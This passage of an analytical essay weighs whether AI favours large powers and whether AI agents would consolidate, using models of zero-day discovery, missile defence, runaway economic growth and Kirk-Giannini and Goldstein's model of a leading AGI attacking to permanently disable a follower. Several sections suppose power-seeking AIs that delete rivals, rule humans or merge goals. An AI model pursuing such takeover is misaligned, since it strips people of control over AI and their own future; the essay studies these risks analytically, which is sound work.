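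Production scale therefore favours large powers. The argument is strong, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. Scale is a weaker reason for states to merge, because allies can share software at almost no cost and, unlike towns that shared a ring of fortresses, can withhold the next update from a member that doesn't pay.

### Gaps in software

Size affects cyberattacks differently. Many of the most dangerous use *zero-days*, flaws in software that its developers and users don't know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe model the search for these flaws in a system that has N of them. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. They assume that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that no new flaws appear during the search, and that flaws don't get harder to find until none are left.

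The attacker finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger. The chance that the defender has missed any given one is (N − D)/N, or zero if D is larger than N. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each put in an effort of 10, the attacker ends up with 9 zero-days. At 50 each it has 25, at 90 it has 9, and at 100 it has none. Raising both efforts equally first helps the attacker, who finds more flaws that the defender has missed, and then helps the defender, who eventually finds them all.

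The effect is less even when the powers are unequal. The table is for a hypothetical case in which a large power always puts in four times as much effort as a small one, each has its own system with 100 flaws, and better tools multiply both efforts.

| Effort of small and large power | Zero-days the large power has against the small one | Zero-days the small power has against the large one |
|---|---|---|
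| 5 and 20 | 19 | 4 |
| 20 and 80 | 64 | 4 |
| 40 and 160 | 60 | 0 |
| 80 and 320 | 20 | 0 |
| 100 and 400 | 0 | 0 |

When the large power has found all its own flaws, the small one has found only 25 of its 100, and the large power can exploit the other 75. Good enough tools eventually make both safe, but the small power is in the most danger before then.

Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different automated tools may find the same flaws, which would help defenders. If the two sides' discoveries overlapped completely, the attacker would have A − D zero-days, which is none at equal effort. But a large power with an effort of 80 would still have 60 zero-days against a small one with an effort of 20, compared with 64 before.

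Small states benefit from running much the same software as everyone else. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone with an interest in fixing a program as its defender, and a fix that an American company makes also protects Estonia if Estonians install it. Small states can share in this large defence without giving up any independence, though a large state that finds a flaw may keep it secret.

In tests in 2026, leading AI models completed much longer and harder hacking tasks than those of a year earlier. This shows that effort is growing, but not how close defenders are to finding every flaw, especially since developers keep writing new code. The RAND report suggests that AI could help more by preventing flaws. If the small power in the second row of the table had 50 flaws instead of 100, the large power would have 30 zero-days against it instead of 64. But AI security tools can themselves be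 hacked. The evidence that better tools will eventually favour defenders is mostly theoretical, and the evidence on who gains in the meantime is weaker still.

Missiles don't follow the same pattern. If each interceptor has a chance P of stopping its missile, and each missile that gets past has a chance Q of hitting, then A missiles facing D interceptors score

Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

hits on average. With P at 0.7, Q at 1 and two interceptors for every missile, ten missiles score 0.9 hits and a hundred score nine. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fill the sky with enough interceptors to reverse this, since they would get in each other's way. A small power with enough missiles can therefore keep threatening a large one even if the large one matches every purchase. They think that defending drones, which can hover and attack several enemies in turn, might fill the gaps against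 a swarm, but they are far from certain of it.

### Computing power as a source of strength

If software matters more in war, the computers that train and run AI may matter more too. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, raises but doesn't answer the question of whether a country with ten times its rival's computing power could make scientific discoveries decisively faster. If militarily important AI needs far more computing than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could build it, and other countries might become militarily irrelevant unless they reached agreements. If it needs little computing, small groups could acquire dangerous capabilities.

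The evidence so far is mixed on whether AI favors large countries. Only a few countries produce the most advanced models, and they have spent enormous sums, but many groups are not far behind and better algorithms keep lowering the cost. A country can also rent a model it could not build, much as Renaissance towns hired gunners, though the owner can cut off access. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells AI, but the paper gives as much space to the case where computing matters little.

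Pruet and colleagues also consider how suddenly an advantage might appear. An AI that plans further ahead than its opponent could lay a trap whose harm lies beyond the opponent's planning horizon. A small lead would then bring no benefit up to some point and a large benefit beyond it, which would make war more decisive. A weaker side that expects such a jump has a reason to attack before it happens, but if the benefits come gradually, it loses more by attacking than by waiting. These arguments rest on logic rather than evidence, so they are more useful for deciding what to watch for than for predicting what will happen.

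### Does the balance ever shift much?

Some people doubt that any of this will change much, because past technological revolutions seem to have left the offence-defence balance about where it was. Between 1400 and 2013, war killed between roughly 1 and 100 of every 100,000 people in the world each year, with almost no long-run trend. The rate was about as high in 1640, when soldiers had swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and bombers. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, but hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. One explanation is that attackers also have to defend. A conqueror must hold what he takes and a hacker must protect his own computers, so a technology that helps attack or defence doesn't give anyone a lasting lead.

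War deaths are a poor measure of how easy it is to attack, though. They depend on how many people a government will sacrifice before it gives up, and the First World War killed millions partly because defence was so strong. The record of the internet is also hard to interpret, because people put their money online only after encryption had become good enough to protect it. In the 1940s, teams of mathematicians could break the codes of a great power. Now anyone can download encryption that probably no government can break, which is a very large shift towards defence.

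A steady death rate can also hide large changes in which states survive. Between 1490 and 1790 the rate showed no lasting trend, while Europe's territorial concentration more than doubled. The balance between attack and defence may take a long time to return to its old level, as it did between the first good siege guns and the bastioned fortress. The sceptics may well be right about the average over centuries, but a small state could be conquered in the decades before defences catch up with a new weapon.

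## Whether AI agents would consolidate or stay separate

In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), Beren Millidge contrasts a future in which a single AI controls everything with one in which many AIs coexist in a more or less stable balance. Predictions of either future rest on argument, but we can test some steps in those arguments against the history of states.

### One AI in many copies

A single AI is more likely to end up in control if Wei Dai is right that copies of one AGI would avoid the waste that differing aims cause in large organisations. Dai thought that this waste grows faster than the number of people, so companies stop growing even in industries that reward size. A company whose workers were all AIs loyal to its chief executive could grow much larger. Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run a whole economy, and he thought it plausible that some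 governments would try it.

The same reasoning applies to armies and tax offices. Very large empires seem to have raised much less tax per head than western European states, possibly because their officials served their own interests. Qin broke up hostile alliances partly with bribes. An empire staffed by copies of one AI might avoid both problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* that such a system would have no unhappy employees for a competitor to bribe. Carl Shulman wrote that a society of software copies of human minds might accept enormous casualties to get what it wanted.

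In the discussion under Wei Dai's post, Rohin Shah doubted that loyalty was the whole problem. When he worked in large companies, he shared their aims but couldn't easily understand their huge, complicated plans. Explaining a whole plan to every copy of an AI could also take a lot of resources. Dai replied that a merged company could let its divisions work almost separately and step in only for the rare gains from coordination. Shah came to agree that differences in aims hurt companies more than difficulties in communication do. Dai kept some doubt, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that people with identical values could still coordinate quite badly. Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected Soviet central planning to outperform markets, which he called a cautionary tale for anyone, including himself, who predicts the future from theory.

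Neither had measurements, and some waste would surely remain. Most Soviet soldiers on the southern front at Kursk had no target on most days, and more loyalty would not have changed that. Copies of one AI would also share its flaws, so an enemy who learned to deceive one copy could deceive them all.

Even if Dai is right about efficiency, the savings concentrate power only where one side has much better AI than the others. If five countries have similar systems, each can put its economy under copies of one AI, and all five become more efficient. The larger ones may still gain somewhat more, because they had more waste to remove. Suppose a country has ten times its neighbour's resources but gets only half as much force out of each unit, so it is five times as strong. If AI removes that waste, it becomes ten times as strong. This would be harder on small countries, but it is a much smaller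 change than one AI taking over the world.

### Growing faster than everyone else

A country could also become far stronger than its rivals without fighting them, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, works out how. When countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can spend its output on more AI and robots, which produce more output, and growth may speed up as the economy gets bigger. In a simple formula for this, an economy that starts at Y₀ has an output after t years of

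Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

At any moment, an economy of size Y grows at a rate of kY, so one twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.001, two countries with economies of 60 and 40 units start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

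The smaller country nearly triples its output and still ends up with 2 per cent of the total. Two months later the formula gives an infinite output, which no economy can reach, so the formula can describe only part of any real country's growth.

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all the other countries trade with each other, they grow as one economy three times its size, and the United States falls behind. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. Forethought thinks the country that leads in AI could get there, because Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A 25 per cent share can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, from 1:3 to 8:3, the American share would be 73 per cent, close to Forethought's figure of 70.

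Copying is the most serious objection to the idea that a leader in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, copied American training methods and improved on them. American companies would also earn a great deal by helping foreigners use their AI, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leader could outgrow the world only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home. It also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

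Britain's history supports the objection. Its industrial lead helped it to conquer many countries that had not industrialised, but not its main rivals. Germany and the United States copied British industry, and by 1900 each was making more steel than Britain.

A single company would have a harder task than a country. Before its competitors caught up, it would need to own more than half of the world's machines, buildings and other physical capital, which is worth about $400 trillion in total. In Forethought's example, the company starts with $1 trillion of self-reproducing capital and has nine months, so the capital must double every month to reach $512 trillion. The original estimate was that such capital would double about once a year soon after AGI arrived, but according to a later note, faster doubling is more plausible.

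### Theft and threats against the leader

A lead in AI research could matter sooner than a lead in output. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a case where AI improves its successors so quickly that the first project to build AGI could disarm every other military power and effectively become a world government. How likely this is depends on how fast and how long the improvement continues, and how much the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its own government has much more force and can take it over. Foreign governments could threaten war, or withhold the parts that chip factories need, until the leader shared its model. A consortium of several governments would be harder to threaten, so an alliance to build AGI could become a form of consolidation.

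Rivals can also steal the model. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), developers' current computer security can't prevent theft by states. A state with enough skill could then catch up by improving what it stole, so a huge lead is unlikely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives more weight to the possibility that a small lead could widen rapidly once one side has automated AI research. Both arguments are reasonable, and which is right depends on whether rivals can steal and improve models faster than the leader's AI can improve.

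Nuclear weapons would make attacking a rival very dangerous even for a leader with excellent AI. Rodriguez, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, reports the guests' view that a first strike that was 95 per cent effective would not give a country dominance, because 75 of 1,500 warheads would survive. A government could never be sure of reaching even 95 per cent, because nobody can rehearse such a strike on the real target. The guests thought a cyberattack on the networks connecting leaders to their weapons was perhaps a more plausible way to prevent retaliation.

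A country with a decisive advantage might also choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet programme. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* calls it implausible that several groups could hold such an advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The American case is only a partial counterexample to this claim, because the American arsenal was small for most of those years and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

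### Weapons that almost anyone could make

Some people expect AI to make weapons of mass destruction cheap, for example by helping small groups design pathogens, and argue that only central control could then keep anyone safe. Defenders would have to prepare for every such weapon, because an attacker could choose any they had missed. Governments can deter each other by threatening retaliation, but this works less well as more people get such weapons, because some of them will be reckless or hard to identify.

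Suppose each holder has a 0.1 per cent chance of using the weapon in any year. With five holders, the chance that at least one of them uses it within 50 years is about 22 per cent. With 500 holders, it is practically certain.

This is a good argument for keeping such weapons in few hands, but that doesn't have to mean a single holder. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concluded that humanity could survive if a handful of governments each controlled a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The closest evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to stop them from spreading, nine states now have them, and the number of states without them has grown. However, a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can look for. If people could make a comparable weapon with software and common laboratory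 supplies, a ban might require inspections inside every country, which would reduce each country's independence even if the number of governments stayed the same.

### Attack time, defence time and lag

How many AIs will end up shaping the future, if any of them seek power? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, call this the *polarity problem* and use a simple model to study it in a draft paper. Two AGIs appear, one later than the other. The leader prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower, and the follower prepares a defence that would stop any attack. The model has four lengths of time:

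- takeoff time (TT), which each AGI needs before it can start to prepare an attack or a defence
- lag time (LT), by which the follower starts later than the leader
- attack time (AT), which the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack
- defence time (DT), which the follower needs to plan and complete its defence

The leader attacks at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides, so it cancels out. The leader ends up alone if

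AT < LT + DT

and both survive if AT is longer than LT + DT. A follower that can prepare as quickly as the leader will still lose, because it has to make up for its late start.

The top two rows of the table show the paper's example, in which scarcer resources make both attack and defence take 50 per cent longer. The bottom two rows are variations on that example. All times are in days.

| Case | Attack time | Lag + defence time | Result |
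|---|---|---|---|
| Ample resources | 100 | 51 + 50 = 101 | The leader ends up alone |
| Scarcer resources | 150 | 51 + 75 = 126 | Both survive |
| Ample resources, but the follower copies quickly | 100 | 20 + 50 = 70 | Both survive |
| A faster attack and no lag at all | 40 | 0 + 50 = 50 | The leader ends up alone |

Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 days and a defence 3 days, the leader almost certainly ends up alone. If the averages are 15, 30 and 3 days, the chance of that is about 0.3 per cent. The model is useful for seeing what the answer depends on, but its predictions are only as reliable as the guesses about the times.

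There is a provisional case that defence takes longer than attack, but it relies on the finding that attackers have the advantage in software when both sides make small efforts. That advantage may reverse when both make large ones. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) questions whether anyone can yet predict how AI will change the relative speeds of attack and defence. Programs already scan networks automatically, and some attacks have to wait until a person opens an email. Attackers often move slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms, and defenders can slow them further by limiting file transfers or requiring human approval. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) likewise holds that the net advantage of AI in cyber conflict "is not predetermined" and that policy can shape it.

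An AGI that could win might still prefer not to attack. Let W be the value it puts on winning, F on attacking and failing, and N on leaving its rival alone. If p is its chance of success, it attacks when

pW + (1 − p)F > N

Suppose W is 100, N is 60 and F is 50. Attacking is worthwhile if p is above 20 per cent. If a failed attack would lead to retaliation and end all trade, so that F is 0, p must be above 60 per cent. If the AGI is also nearly as happy sharing the world as ruling it, so that N is 90, p must be above 90 per cent.

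Peace is also more likely when there are more rivals. An AGI with an 80 per cent chance of defeating each of five rivals has only a 33 per cent chance of defeating them all, if the results are independent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that an AGI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has a strong reason to defend itself first, because if it is behind and prepares an attack, it can lose everything before the attack is ready.

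The model assumes that a completed defence works for ever and that the two AGIs interact only once. The history of weapons suggests that this overstates the follower's chances. Italian cities had to rebuild their fortifications as guns improved, and Ukrainian engineers have to update their drones every few weeks. If the follower has a 90 per cent chance of having its defence ready in each round, it has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds.

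Another assumption that may overstate the chance of war is that the AGIs can't avoid it by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this with an argument from the political scientist James Fearon, who showed that rational opponents may fight if they hide information from each other or can't trust each other's promises. If a follower gave the leader some of its resources to avoid an attack, the leader would become stronger and could attack anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein expects both problems to be especially likely between AIs and humans, because people have trouble measuring AI abilities and interpreting AI systems.

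### How AI agents differ from states

If states are a good guide, AI agents will consolidate when size brings a large advantage in conflict and stay separate when defence takes few resources. Five differences between states and AI agents affect how well this inference holds. The claims here about AI agents rest on argument, because nobody has observed them bargaining or fighting over comparable stakes.

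The most important difference between states and AI agents is that agents might be able to make enforceable promises to each other. Towns lost their independence partly because their leagues couldn't make members pay for a common defence. Two AI agents might be able to read each other's code, or build a third system that held deposits from both and punished either one if it failed to contribute. They could then pool their forces and keep separate goals. In the three-rival contest, each ally would gain as much as partners who share one treasury. This weakens the inference from history that agents would consolidate, because they could have the military benefits of size without becoming one power.

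The inference still holds if agents can't check each other's promises. Researchers can only partly interpret the numbers that make up an AI model, and an agent could show its ally one program while running another. Enforceable promises could also help aggressors. Forethought imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output, 51 of whom form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49. The 51 might hesitate to do this, because 26 of them could later do the same to the other 25. If AI let them credibly promise never to split, they would hesitate less, and the 49 outsiders would lose their influence even though nobody had merged.

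Ruling others would probably be easier for an AI agent than it was for a king. A king had to govern the people of any province he took, whereas an AI that captured a rival's computers could delete the rival and run its own copies there. In Alesina and Spolaore's formula, the most efficient size for a country rises tenfold if the cost of differing preferences falls to a hundredth of its original value. The difficulty of governing conquered people was one of the main limits on conquerors, so removing it would strengthen the case that military advantage leads to consolidation.

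An AI that ruled human beings could still meet the kind of resistance that France met in Algeria, and copies of an AI that learned different things in different places might come to disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that a state that won a race to superintelligence might be unable to keep itself stable.

Territory protects AI agents less than it protected states, but they also depend on it less. An attack through a computer network loses almost no strength over distance, so mountains can't shelter an agent. However, an agent can keep copies of itself in many places, so an enemy who captures one data centre has not destroyed it. A hidden copy still has little power without computers to run on, and the chips and power stations that give an agent its strength stand on land that some state controls. Hiding might keep AI agents alive as distance kept some states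 alive, but the two work so differently that Europe's geography is a poor guide to what agents would do. This difference doesn't clearly favour either consolidation or separation.

Rivals in Europe copied each other's guns before any king could use a lead to conquer the rest. The importance of a lead depends on how much the leader improves before the others catch up. At Hoffman's estimate of 0.5 per cent improvement a year, a gunmaker twenty years behind needed about 10 per cent more labour and materials to make the same gun. If an AI's abilities, measured on some scale, doubled every three months, it would be four times as capable as a rival six months behind and 256 times as capable as one two years behind. Theft could cut the delay to days, which would favour agents staying separate.

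Fast copying would also help a conqueror. Prussia had to reform Silesia's tax collection before it could double the province's revenue, but an AI could put captured computers to work almost at once and use them in its next war. The historical lesson that copying preserves a balance is therefore weaker for AI agents. It holds only if AI spreads quickly compared with how fast it improves.

The last difference is that AI agents might need less trust to merge. A town that gave up its walls had to trust the ruler it joined, while a baron could keep his castle as insurance. Wei Dai suggested that AIs could merge their utility functions, which are numerical descriptions of what they want. If both could verify the merged agent's goals, neither would need to keep a separate force. This possibility strengthens the case that military advantages of size would lead AI agents to consolidate, because they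 would have less to fear from merging.

A merged agent may disappoint one of the partners even if it keeps to the merger agreement. Suppose the merged agent, with a weight of 70 per cent on forests and 30 on cathedrals, can use any piece of land for either. If each extra hectare is worth as much as the last, a hectare of forest adds 0.7 to its score and a hectare of cathedrals adds 0.3, so it plants forests everywhere and builds no cathedrals. If the value of each goal rises with the logarithm of the land it gets, the agent divides the land 70 to 30. A partner that values each extra hectare as much as the last should therefore ask for a guaranteed share of the land, or for a lottery before the merger that gives it a 30 per cent chance of getting all of it.

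Developers can't yet give an AI exact goals or reliably verify which goals it has. Until they or the agents can, an agent that merges with another has to trust it, much as a town had to trust a king. An agent that can defend itself well therefore has a strong reason to stay separate.
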